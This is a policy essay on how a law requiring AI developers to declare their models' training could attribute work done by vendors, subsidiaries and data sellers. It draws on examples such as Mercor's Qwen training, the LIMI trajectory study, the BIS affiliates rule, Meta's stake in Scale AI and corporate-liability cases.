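A vendor with good tasks can also do the training. *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (September 2026) describes how researchers at Mercor and the makers of SkyRL, a free software package for reinforcement learning, trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba. They used 1,928 tasks that experts had written in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents and its own email and chat. The model started with reinforcement learning, without first imitating examples, and made 16 attempts at each task.

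The researchers then tested it on 480 tasks from Mercor's own benchmark. None of the simulated companies or instructions in these tasks appear in the training set. A task counts as a success only if the answer meets every item on the experts' checklist. The first-try success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor found that repeated tests of the same model could differ by one to three points, which is much less than the 11-point gain.

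The test tasks cover the same three professions and have the same format as the training tasks, so this is a fairly easy test of what the model learned. Mercor therefore repeated it with different tools, and most of the improvement remained. The model also did better on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. A smaller Qwen model kept more of its gains in both checks. Neither model is close to the best available. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 82.4% on Mercor's current leaderboard, though the benchmark may have changed since September.

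Mercor, which sells the data, concludes that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the data. The best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points on the smaller model, while training as a whole added 10 to 12 points to each model. But the researchers never compared different tasks using the same algorithm, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Mercor's data from the effect of training on any decent data.

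The evidence that the environment matters is better. Before any training, the researchers repaired faults such as a presentation tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. Together with a few improvements to how the model used its tools, these repairs raised the smaller model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69%. Mercor estimates that this gain was about as large as the gain from one full round of training on the unrepaired version. A vendor that delivers a sloppy environment could therefore considerably reduce the performance of its customer's model, and the customer might blame the model.

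Even this training run depended on several other companies. Modal, a cloud company, hosted the simulated workplaces, and Anyscale helped set up the training cluster. An AI judge, accessed through an online service, scored some of the work. Alibaba's only visible role was publishing the original model, Qwen. Anyone can train Qwen without asking Alibaba, so the experiment doesn't support ChinaTalk's report of a sale to Alibaba.

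#### From experiment to delivery

No customer ordered Mercor's Qwen training, so it is only the closest public parallel to a vendor returning a trained checkpoint to a customer. In commissioned work, the customer would send its model to Mercor, which would train it in the same way, return the new weights and keep the training logs.

In Mercor's earlier projects, three companies contributed to a single model. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report that Applied Compute, a company that specialises in reinforcement learning, trained an open model on fewer than 1,000 of Mercor's tasks and nearly doubled its success rate. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, February 2026) describes a second round with almost 2,000 tasks, this time starting from GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The finished model is called "Applied Compute: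 Small", a name that mentions neither Z.ai nor Mercor. A law firm that bought it would have to ask three companies about their parts of the training.

Mercor has published the Qwen weights in *ApexAgents-SkyRL-Recipe*, an online collection. Anyone who builds on them starts from another company's base model with the agentic training already included. Unlike most vendors, Mercor also published the training code and its test records, so a careful user could describe much of how the model was trained.

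### Buying trajectories (arrangement 4)

Lastly, the buyer may get only examples of an agent at work. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes how the founder of a profitable AI app asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading. The friend suggested that he give up on products and sell his users' data. At the going rate, 10,000 records would bring in 10 to 30 million yuan (about $1.5 to $4.4 million). According to Huxiu, data companies now normally get orders worth millions or tens of millions of yuan.

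Those records mostly show people using software. A vendor could also train its own agent by reinforcement learning and sell records of its successful attempts in the same form, although no public account describes a vendor doing exactly this. The buyer would then fine-tune its own model to imitate them. This method, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce what a strong "teacher" model wrote while doing a task, is the dominant pattern in research according to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a paper on teaching a model to direct other agents.

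The seller's grader still influences the student. In *Training the Orchestrator*, the researchers kept a trajectory only if separate checking programs confirmed that it ended in a valid plan. A vendor would presumably discard failures too, so the buyer would receive only the attempts that passed and might not know what the grader checked for or how many attempts it rejected.

#### What 78 examples can do

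How much this matters depends on how well a model can learn agentic skill from records of another model's work. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Z.ai's GLM-4.5 on only 78 trajectories. Sixty of the tasks came from developers and researchers, and the team made the other 18 from real changes to software projects. Four doctoral students worked through all the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the agent, retrying each one until it succeeded. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens.

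The team tested the resulting model on AgencyBench, a set of software and research tasks, and compared it with GLM-4.5 models they had fine-tuned on three other collections of trajectories. The last column below shows results from a separate test in which the model acts as a shop's customer-service agent.

| Trajectories used to fine-tune GLM-4.5 | Number | AgencyBench | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
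| None | 0 | 45.1% | 36.8% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% | 45.6% |
| CC-Bench (coding) | 260 | 29.2% | 39.6% |
| AFM (web tasks) | 7,610 | 36.7% | 13.2% |
| AFM (coding) | 10,000 | 47.8% | 16.7% |

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller version of GLM-4.5 on the same 78 trajectories, and its AgencyBench score doubled from 17.0% to 34.3%.

These numbers call for some caution because AgencyBench has only ten tasks, though each has several stages, and they come from the same two fields as the training examples. The paper's sample query, which asks for a Gomoku board game in five stages, closely matches one of the ten. If that query was among the 78 training examples, the model had practised part of the test. GLM-4.5 was also already a capable agent, so the examples may have taught it to use its existing skills with a particular set of tools more than they taught it new skills.

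The results outside AgencyBench support this more modest reading. Xiao and colleagues report that the average over a wider group of tests rose from 43.0% to 57.2%, but that group includes AgencyBench. The average of the other seven scores rose from about 42.1% to 45.6%. Without the command-line software in which the researchers had recorded the trajectories, the average barely changed, going from 48.7% to 50.0%.

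Still, a jump of 28 points from 78 examples is a lot, even on a narrow test. At the Chinese price of about 10,000 yuan for a complex record, such a collection would cost about $110,000. The computing involved is tiny as well. The 78 trajectories contain about 3.3 million tokens, and training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Even if every one of GLM-4.5's 355 billion parameters were active, one pass through the data would take

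6 × (3.55 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The reporting threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is 10²² operations, about 1,400 times what this fine-tuning run used. The run would not have to be reported unless the authority added its compute to that of GLM-4.5's original training.

#### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Imitation can make a model worse. Of the other three collections in the table, two lowered GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, and the two largest cut its customer-service score by more than half. The buyer of a large set of trajectories may therefore pay a lot for a model that is good at the tasks in the set but worse at others.

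This fits earlier research. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) summarises studies in which supervised fine-tuning tended to make models memorise their training prompts and do worse on unfamiliar ones, while reinforcement learning improved performance on both. One proposed explanation is that imitation pushes the weights too rigidly towards one task. In the paper's own experiments, however, ordinary supervised fine-tuning could generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, if the training data were suitable. LIMI's result is consistent with this, since the 78 carefully prepared examples did not lower the customer-service score and may have raised it.

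Reinforcement learning also has limits. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained this way did well on new tasks in a familiar environment. Training in several environments, either mixed together or one after another, helped a lot in transferring their skills to different ones. Mercor's Qwen models kept most of their gains with different tools, but they learned from almost 2,000 tasks in many simulated companies. Mercor and LIMI used different models, data and tests, so their results can't show which method transfers better.

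For now, a finished checkpoint looks like a more reliable way to acquire another company's agentic training than a file of trajectories, because the checkpoint contains everything the model learned. A model that is already competent can still learn a good deal from trajectories, especially if the buyer wants it for similar work.

Reinforcement learning and imitation are also becoming harder to tell apart. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5, it found points where the model had made a mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, and inserted a hint there. The model with the hint then served as the teacher for the same model without it. Cursor did this alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, on the same trajectories. A declaration form with one box for reinforcement learning and another for imitation would have no obvious place for this.

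### Copying without a contract

A company can also train on another developer's outputs without buying anything from it. LIMI trained GLM-4.5 on recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5 performing tasks, without access to OpenAI's weights, environments or graders. A competitor could do the same in secret through ordinary customer accounts, as some Chinese data vendors reportedly do.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and governments have begun to argue about it. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry asserted that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry named no company in the statement as CNA quotes it.

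The copier holds its own weights and runs its own fine-tuning, so it could truthfully declare that it did all the training itself. It might describe the trajectories as "synthetic data" and leave out whose model generated them. If the copied model is available only through an online service, its developer may have logs of the suspicious accounts, but those logs won't show what the copier did with the answers.

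Copying from an open model leaves even less evidence. Many of the leading Chinese models are free to download, and a company that runs one on its own machines can generate as many trajectories as it likes without the original developer seeing any of them. The licence may even allow it. Only the company that did the copying would have records, and a regulator would have no supplier to question and no contract to inspect.

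## When does an ownership stake make a company's training its owner's?

Ownership is the easiest connection between two companies to check, because shares have registered holders and a percentage is harder to dispute than a claim about who made the decisions. A law on training declarations could therefore start by requiring a company to declare the training done by any company in which it holds at least half the shares.

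The United States introduced a test of this kind for export controls in 2025 and kept it in force for six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology, calls it the affiliates rule. BIS wrote the rule to keep goods away from certain foreign buyers, so it fits AI training rather badly, but the rule shows in detail how an ownership test works and what it misses.

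### From a list of names to a percentage

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. American export rules require a licence to send them certain goods, software or technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security usually starts from a presumption of refusal. According to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, since updated), the list began in 1997 with buyers who might pass goods to weapons programmes. The grounds for listing are now much broader.

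A listing used to cover the named company and its branches, but not a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm under another name and order through it until BIS noticed and listed that firm too, which BIS often had to do.

The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, replaced the name check with an ownership threshold. The restrictions automatically extend to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more (Federal Register, 2025). The same threshold applies to companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List, a separate list of foreign military buyers, and by some parties under Treasury sanctions. BIS can exempt a particular affiliate if it sees no significant risk that goods will reach the listed owner.

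### Adding up stakes and tracing chains

The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners. In BIS's example, Company A owns 35% of Company C and Company B owns 15%, and both A and B are on the Entity List. Their stakes total 50%, so the restrictions extend to C. C is also subject to the stricter of its two owners' licence terms, even if those are the terms for B, which owns only 15%.

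BIS then adds Company D, in which C owns 50%. D is restricted too, because the rule counts stakes held by unlisted companies that are restricted through their owners. The 50% test therefore applies separately at each link in the chain.

The alternative would be to multiply the percentages. Suppose a listed developer, D, owns 60% of a holding company, H, and H owns 50% of a training lab, L.

- Link by link, D's 60% of H passes the test, so H is restricted. H's 50% of L also passes, since exactly half is enough, so L is restricted.
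- By multiplication, D's share of L is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 30%. L would escape.

The rule uses the first method. *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Polk, compares it to a light switch. Once listed ownership of a company reaches 50%, the company counts as fully restricted, and the exact percentage doesn't affect how the rule treats companies further down the chain. In a chain of five companies below a listed owner, with a 50% stake at every link, the owner's economic share of the last company is only about 3%, but the rule still covers that company.

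The same method can miss a majority economic interest. Davis Polk describes a structure in which listed company A owns 49% of B and 40% of C, while B owns the other 60% of C. A's economic share of C is about 69% (0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40). But A's stake in B is one point below the 50% threshold, so B's stake in C doesn't count toward A's total, and A's direct 40% isn't enough. The Treasury, from which BIS took its test, does not consider C covered. BIS has not explicitly addressed this case, but Davis Polk expects it to reach the same result.

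A determined owner could take this further. Let A own 49% of a first company, with outsiders owning the other 51%. A then owns 49% of a second company, and the first company owns the rest. A third company has the same structure, with 49% owned by A and 51% by the second company. After n companies the outsiders' economic share of the last one is 0.51ⁿ, and A's is

1 − 0.51ⁿ.

| Structure | Does the rule cover the last company? | Listed owner's economic share of it |
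|---|---|---|
| 60% of H, which owns 50% of L | Yes | 30% |
| 50% at each of five links | Yes | 3.1% |
| 49% of B and 40% of C, with B owning 60% of C | No, on the Treasury's reading | 69.4% |
| Three companies in the 49/51 pattern | No, on the Treasury's reading | 86.7% |

This looks less absurd if the aim is to find out who is in charge. If every share carries a vote, the outsiders who hold 51% of the first company can outvote A there, use the first company's shares to outvote A in the second, and so on down the chain. A would get most of the profits but have no control. Multiplying the stakes measures A's claim on profits, while the link-by-link method roughly follows majority votes.

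The second question is more useful for AI training because an authority wants the declaring company to produce the tasks, graders and logs, and a majority owner can usually make a subsidiary hand them over. D can direct H, and H may be able to direct L, even if D would receive only 30% of L's dividends. A stake of exactly 50%, like H's in L, may not be enough, because another shareholder may hold the other half and refuse.

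### When the exporter doesn't know who the owners are

A percentage test needs reliable shareholder records, and many companies on the Entity List are in places where those records are hard to get. BIS requires an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner to find out how large the stake is. If the exporter can't, it must apply for a licence or find an exception that allows the sale. The application must name the listed owner and explain how the exporter tried to find the percentage and why the search failed.

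Liability is strict, so an exporter that sells to a restricted affiliate without a licence can be punished even if it didn't know the affiliate had a listed owner. Its knowledge does affect the size of the penalty.

Stakes below 50% don't trigger the restrictions automatically, but BIS treats a significant minority stake as a red flag that the exporter has to investigate before going ahead. It treats other close ties, such as shared board members, the same way. BIS can also list the customer by name, whatever the percentage.

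### The Treasury's rule, and six weeks in force

BIS borrowed the percentage from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American financial sanctions. The law firm White & Case traces OFAC's test to guidance from February 2008. At first OFAC did not add sanctioned shareholders' stakes together. It has done so since its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), so a company with two sanctioned shareholders at 25% each, which was previously free to do business, is now blocked.

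OFAC and BIS adopted the same ownership threshold for different reasons. Sanctions freeze property, and OFAC treats a person who owns half of a company as having an interest in everything the company owns. BIS is concerned about diversion, since a subsidiary might pass restricted goods to its listed parent. It chose the same threshold mainly because exporters already had to check for it. A rule on AI training could use that threshold for the same practical reason, but it would need a separate justification for holding an owner of half the shares responsible for a training run.

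The affiliates rule was soon suspended, and it remains so in early December 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension on 30 October 2025 in a Fox Business interview, not through a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes. The formal notice, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), followed in November. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027.

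For now the older approach applies, so listing a company does not in itself restrict its separate subsidiaries, parents or sister companies. A company that acts as an agent or front for a listed company can still break the law, whether or not ownership links the two.

### The rule runs down, and attribution has to run up

Even if the affiliates rule were in force, it would not make a subsidiary's training count as its parent's. The rule extends restrictions on a listed company to the companies it owns. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) reports BIS's guidance that the rule does not extend them to the listed company's owners.

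A training declaration has the opposite problem, because the rule has to attribute a subsidiary's act to its parent. When SpaceX releases a Grok model that its subsidiary Cursor helped to train, SpaceX makes the declaration, so the rule has to attribute Cursor's training to SpaceX. If one subsidiary trains a model and another subsidiary of the same parent releases it, the rule has to attribute the training first to the parent and then to the subsidiary that released the model.

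Kharon, a company that sells ownership data to exporters, describes a case that shows how the affiliates rule can miss a listed company's sister company. BIS listed E-Science, a Beijing supplier, in July 2021, but did not list its majority owner. A week later, the owner set up a new company at the same address, in what looks like a similar business. He owns all of it, but his ownership would not bring it under the affiliates rule because he is not listed himself. Kharon warns that restricted goods could pass through the new company, but does not show that any did.

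BIS's reasoning still offers some support for attributing a subsidiary's training to its owner. The agency restricts subsidiaries because it fears that what they receive will end up with the parent. Model weights are even easier to pass to a parent than chips, since a subsidiary can send a copy and keep the original. If BIS is right to expect goods to move between a subsidiary and its majority owner, a regulator has at least as much reason to expect weights to do so.

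Reversing the test to attribute a company's training to its owners would create new problems, though, including how to treat combined stakes. In BIS's example, A's 35% and B's 15% together bring C under restrictions, and nobody has to decide which owner is responsible. Suppose C trains an agent. If the law adds the stakes together, it still has to specify whether the training is attributed to A, B or both. If it considers each owner separately, neither reaches 50%, so the training is attributed to neither. The same would happen with a joint venture owned in equal thirds by two AI developers and a cloud company.

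The reversed test would also cover too much. A restriction sensibly applies to everything a subsidiary buys, because any of it might be diverted. But a subsidiary's training work may have nothing to do with its parent's models. A data vendor owned by a developer may build environments for several of the developer's competitors, and it would be silly to make the owner declare all that work as its own training. Ownership can determine whose records the declaring company must search, but the law would also need a test for whether the work went into the model being declared.

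An ownership test is also harder to time for training than for exports. An exporter can check who owns the customer on the day the goods ship, but training goes on for months, and a company can change owners in the meantime, as Cursor did. The test would treat Cursor as an outsider if applied on the day Grok 4.6 was released and as a subsidiary if applied a week later, even though the work was the same.

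Ownership is easier for a declaring company to check than for an exporter. An exporter has to investigate a stranger's shareholders, while a declaring company only has to know which companies it owns, and its accountants need that information anyway. Sister companies are harder, since one subsidiary usually has no power to demand another's training logs, though their parent does.

### Meta's 49% of Scale AI

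In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data vendor Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. The shares carried no voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" group but kept his seat on Scale's board, and some of his staff went with him.

The affiliates rule does not apply to the deal, because both companies are American, but the deal shows how a similar rule would work. Meta's 49% stake is one percentage point below the threshold, so under an ownership rule copied from BIS, nothing Scale did would count as Meta's. If Meta had bought 50%, Scale's work would probably have counted as Meta's even without voting rights, because BIS's test concerns ownership and not control.

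Scale's other customers began to leave even though the deal was for less than a majority stake. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend around $200 million with the company that year, but Reuters reported within days of the deal that Google was preparing to leave and talking to Scale's competitors. OpenAI, which had already been cutting back its work with Scale, also ended it.

The customers' reaction is decent evidence that a 49% owner can be close enough to matter, but it doesn't show that the threshold is too high. The customers worried that Meta might learn their training priorities, which is a separate issue from whether Scale's work counts as Meta's training. That depends on whose model the work was for. If Scale built environments for a Meta model, Meta should describe them in its declaration, even if it owned no shares in Scale. If Scale built environments for Google,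 they were part of Google's training, and would have been even if Meta had bought the whole company.

BIS's treatment of minority stakes suits Meta's investment in Scale better than its percentage threshold does. Under that approach, a large minority stake and a shared director would both be reasons to look more closely. An authority could then ask Meta what work Scale had done for its models and request the contracts. It would not have to assume from the shareholding that all of Scale's work was Meta's, or that none of it was.

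An ownership search would miss most of the data vendors, because the developers that use them are mostly customers, not shareholders. Of the six ways to divide agentic training, an ownership test reliably covers only the first, in which a subsidiary or sister company trains the model. The other five depend on contracts or on control without ownership.

### The Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

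In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore units of the Chinese technology groups Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A supplier that checked only the customer's country would have missed the Chinese parent company.

The affiliates rule might not have changed this even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not suspended it. It would cover a Singapore subsidiary only if listed parties owned at least half of it, directly or through other companies, so a Chinese parent alone would not be enough. A rule based on nationality needs a different test. The one in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for example, depends partly on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

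A training declaration wouldn't depend on whether anyone was on a list. Suppose a Singapore subsidiary used an American model to produce trajectories, and its Chinese parent fine-tuned a model on them. The American company's records would show a customer in Singapore, and the parent could truthfully declare that it had never bought anything from that company. If a rule attributed a majority-owned subsidiary's work to its parent, the parent would have to declare where the trajectories came from, including which model had produced them.

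If the parent instead passed the trajectories to a second subsidiary, which trained and released the model, that subsidiary would be the declaring company and a sister of the company in Singapore. It might own no shares in the Singapore company and know very little about it. A test that covered only the declaring company's own subsidiaries would miss the purchase again.

### Is a fixed percentage worth having?

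The best argument for a bright line is that everyone can apply it in advance. Before a training run, a company could tell from its own share register whether a subsidiary's work will count, and an inspector could check the answer without proving who gave instructions to whom. New subsidiaries would count from the day the parent created them. BIS wanted this partly to reduce its own work, because it had been adding affiliates to the list one at a time. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it had to name every subsidiary whose training counted, since a group can set up a new company faster than an agency can issue a rule.

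#### Restructuring to 49%

One objection to an ownership threshold is that companies will arrange their shares to stay below it. Some evidence suggests that owners do move shares when rules change. Kharon found that a British aviation entrepreneur transferred several companies to relatives and associates before and after BIS listed him in 2020 over an alleged scheme to obtain helicopters for Iran. He denied any knowledge of the scheme. Two days after BIS announced the affiliates rule, he transferred his whole stake in one company to two people close to him. The timing suggests he may have been responding to the rule, but the records do not show his reasons, and Kharon has a commercial interest in making ownership look hard to trace.

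BIS partly addresses this problem, because minority stakes still require investigation, the agency can list a company by name even if listed owners hold less than 50% of it, and acting as a front for a listed company is illegal whatever the ownership percentage. BIS also invited comments on whether to lower the threshold. A threshold of 25%, for example, would cover Meta's stake in Scale, but companies could restructure to stay below that too, and the rule would cover more investors who have no say in how a model is trained.

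An owner that sells down to 49% also gives up real control if the buyer is independent, because it loses its majority. It gives up much less if the buyer is a relative, or if a contract gives it everything it wanted from the majority. An AI developer could sell 51% of its training subsidiary to a friendly fund and sign an exclusive contract with the subsidiary the same day, and an ownership rule alone would not cover that arrangement.

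#### The cost of tracing owners

Exporters' lawyers were more worried about the work involved. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out that exporters could no longer rely on the government's combined list of restricted parties, which omits affiliates restricted only because of the percentage owned. BIS suggested private screening services. The firm wanted to know how much checking BIS expects when nothing looks suspicious, and how BIS would decide on a licence if it couldn't identify the owners either. The firm hoped a public internet search would be enough for a small exporter.

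BIS estimated that the rule would bring 245 extra licence applications a year. At its official figure of 29.4 minutes per form, that comes to 120 hours of paperwork for the entire country. This estimate leaves out most of the burden, because exporters also have to check many customers that turn out to have no listed owner, and those checks never lead to an application. BIS acknowledged that the rule could take more time and resources than looking up names, but replied that companies should already be doing the same analysis for Treasury sanctions.

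This objection is much weaker for training declarations, at least where the declaring company is at the top of its group. SpaceX knows that it owns Cursor without using a screening service. The search becomes expensive only if the law also requires developers to trace the owners of every vendor and subcontractor. There is little reason to require that, because the declaration could list the vendors and what they supplied.

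#### A rule that governments can trade

According to Dibble, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the United States suspended the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its licensing regime for rare earth exports. The two-month extension had a Chinese counterpart. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China would suspend its controls on 16 American entities for another two months from 10 November, to carry out an agreement from the two sides' latest trade talks.

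BIS had justified the rule as necessary for national security, and that argument is harder to take seriously when the government can suspend the rule in exchange for something else it wants. The trade may well have been a good one, since rare earths also matter to national security and the government used the rule to win a concession. But that doesn't help exporters, who had to start tracing owners overnight, could stop six weeks later, and may have to start again in January.

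None of this counts against the 50% test itself, which the Treasury has used since 2008. The affiliates rule was easy to trade away because an agency had made it without prior public comment and could suspend it the same way. A rule like that would be particularly awkward for a training declaration, because a developer has to arrange for its subsidiaries to keep logs before training starts. If the duty lapses halfway through a run and returns after the release, the records from the months in between may no longer exist.

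## When does control or a contract count without ownership?

By default, corporate law holds each company responsible only for its own acts. A parent company isn't liable for what its subsidiary does merely because it owns the shares, and a customer has even less reason to be liable for what its supplier does. If a law required developers to declare "their" training without saying whose work that includes, they could rely on this rule to omit everything another company did.

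Courts and legislators have made many exceptions. Some apply to a company that controls another, some to a company that directs a particular operation, and some to a company whose purposes the work serves. To compare them, suppose a developer hires an independent vendor to train its model as an agent. The developer specifies the tasks, the graders and a target score. The vendor chooses the algorithm, runs the training with its own staff and machines, and returns the finished weights. Neither company owns shares in the other, so the 50% test in export controls would not cover the arrangement.

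### Control over a company

American securities law has one of the best-known definitions of control. Rule 405, in eCFR's *Definitions of terms*, defines it as the direct or indirect power to direct the management and policies of a company or other person, or to cause someone else to direct them, whether through voting shares, a contract or anything else. A company's affiliates are the companies that control it, those it controls, and those under common control with it. Sister companies are therefore affiliates, so a regulator using this definition would not have to trace training up to a parent and down again.

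The rule contains no percentage, as Congress intended. Laster (2026), in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, traces this approach to the early 1930s, when investors had no good way to find out who controlled a company and controllers often acted through "dummies", people or firms that held a position in name only. Congress used the word "control" throughout the 1933 and 1934 securities laws but deliberately left it undefined, so that the laws would apply wherever someone actually had control. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the present definition in 1948 and has barely changed it since.

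Someone can control a company without owning any of its shares. Laster cites a 2022 Delaware case in which a creditor owned no stock in a company but held a proxy, a right to vote other people's shares, for 83% of the votes. The judge found it reasonably conceivable that the creditor controlled the company. A supply contract rarely gives the customer that much power. Even a customer that orders one product to a precise specification normally leaves the supplier to decide whom to hire, what to charge and which other customers to take on.

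A startup that builds training environments for a single customer is a harder case. If the contract banned work for competitors and required the customer's approval for the budget and senior hires, the customer would have substantial control over the company. The startup's dependence on the customer's money is weaker evidence of control, because it lets the customer threaten to leave but not give orders.

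### Running the operation: the Bestfoods case

*United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 US Supreme Court case, concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a wholly owned subsidiary to buy the plant's business. The previous owner had polluted the soil and groundwater, and the subsidiary continued to do so. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt five years later. State officials then found thousands of drums of waste on the site, some of them exploding. The federal government expected the clean-up to cost tens of millions of dollars and sued CPC and others under a statute that makes the owners and operators of a polluting facility pay.

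The unanimous opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, sets out two ways for a parent to become liable. First, a court can ignore the legal separation between the companies ("pierce the corporate veil") if the parent has misused that separation for wrongful purposes such as fraud. The parent then answers for what the subsidiary did. Second, the parent can be liable for its own acts if it ran the plant itself, which requires that it managed or directed operations specifically related to the pollution, or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

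The trial judge had found CPC liable mainly because it owned the whole subsidiary and had put its own people on the board and in senior jobs. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because the judge had examined CPC's relationship with the subsidiary instead of its relationship with the plant. People who hold posts in both companies can "change hats", and courts presume that they are acting for the subsidiary when they do its business. For example, a vote by Alexandr Wang on Scale AI's board would presumably count as Scale's act, although he runs AI at Meta. It is also normal for a parent to monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies.

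G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of environmental affairs, was an exception to this pattern. He issued instructions on how the subsidiary should respond to regulators, but he had no post there, so he could only have been acting for CPC. The Supreme Court thought this might be enough to make CPC an operator of the plant and sent the case back for the lower court to examine his role.

The distinction between controlling a company and running its plant is useful for AI. If SpaceX appoints Cursor's directors and approves its budget, it is acting like any other owner. But if a SpaceX engineer with no post at Cursor decides which graders Cursor uses in a training run, SpaceX is helping to run the training. Owning shares is not necessary. The court mentioned that a saboteur who sneaked into the plant at night to release its poisons would also be liable as an operator, so a customer could be one too.

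### Supervision and advice: the Vedanta case

English courts consider a wider range of involvement. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe*, 1,826 Zambians who lived near the Nchanga copper mine alleged that toxic discharges since 2005 had damaged their health and farming, according to Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019). They sued the company that ran the mine and its English parent, Vedanta Resources. In April 2019 the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to continue in England. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* points out that the judgment was only about jurisdiction. The court found the claim against Vedanta arguable, and the parties settled in 2021 before any court decided whether Vedanta was liable.

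A parent company doesn't owe a duty of care to its subsidiary's neighbours just because it is the parent. According to White & Case's *Supreme Court finds that UK domiciled parent company may owe duty*, the Supreme Court also refused to sort the possible exceptions into fixed categories, because there is "no limit" to the ways in which a group can organise its management. The duty depends on how far the parent took part in managing the operations in question, whether by taking them over, intervening, supervising or giving advice. Ashfords' *When may a parent company be liable* gives examples of parents that may be liable, including one that issues group guidelines containing a systemic error and one that claims to supervise its subsidiaries but doesn't.

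Both examples have close equivalents in training. A developer that sent the same faulty grader to three vendors would reproduce the fault in three models. A developer that publicly promised to oversee all training of its models but never looked at a vendor's runs might be worse off legally than one that had promised nothing, which gives developers an unfortunate incentive to promise less.

Vedanta was a parent company, and a customer might persuade a court to treat it differently. But the court relied on ordinary principles of negligence, and within two weeks of the judgment *Implication of UK Supreme Court decision in Vedanta v. Lungowe* (Opinio Juris, 2019) discussed what it could mean for supply chains. Even if courts extend that reasoning to customers, it will mainly help people who have suffered harm. A duty of care does not entitle a regulator to a list of tasks and graders before harm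 occurs.

### Employees, contractors and duties that stay with the hirer

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. A company can also be bound by what its agent does. "Agent" here is a legal term unrelated to AI, and means someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control, such as a broker who signs contracts for a client. A company is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor it hires. To decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, American courts look mainly at who has the right to control how the person works, but they also consider factors such as who supplies the tools and whether the worker runs a separate business.

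Specifying the result is usually not enough to make a contractor an employee. In *Barclays Bank v. Various Claimants* (2020), 126 people alleged that a doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations that Barclays required for employment. The bank had arranged the appointments and given the doctor a form to complete. The UK Supreme Court still held that the bank was not liable, because the doctor was in business on his own account and the bank was one of his clients.

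A contract's label doesn't by itself determine whether a lab controls the work. If a lab tells one of Mercor's experts each day what to write and how, a court could well find that the expert works under the lab's control, even though Mercor pays them. That finding would be much harder to justify for a vendor that takes an order and returns a trained model three months later.

Some duties are non-delegable, meaning a company can hire a contractor to perform them but remains liable if the contractor is careless. *Woodland v. Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson. An outside contractor had supplied the teacher and the lifeguard. The UK Supreme Court decided that the education authority would be liable for any negligence by either of them, even if it had chosen the contractor carefully. The girl was in the school's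 care during school hours, she had no say in who taught her, and the lesson was part of the education the school had undertaken to provide.

Legislators could make the training declaration a non-delegable duty. A developer would then remain responsible for giving a complete account of the training even if its vendor had lost the logs. Legislators would still have to define which training the account must cover, because making a duty non-delegable only prevents a company from passing on a duty it already has.

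### Who decided what the work was for?

European data protection law assigns legal duties largely without regard to which company controls another. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), most duties fall on the "controller", which Article 4 defines as whoever, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. A company that processes data on the controller's behalf is a "processor", and it can be entirely independent of the controller.

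A company can be the controller without seeing the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a company that hires a market research firm to find out who might buy its products. The company sends a list of questions and receives only statistics, but it is still the controller because it decided what the research was for and what information to collect. The Board separates "essential" means, such as which data to collect and how long to keep them, from details such as the choice of software. A processor can decide the details without becoming a controller.

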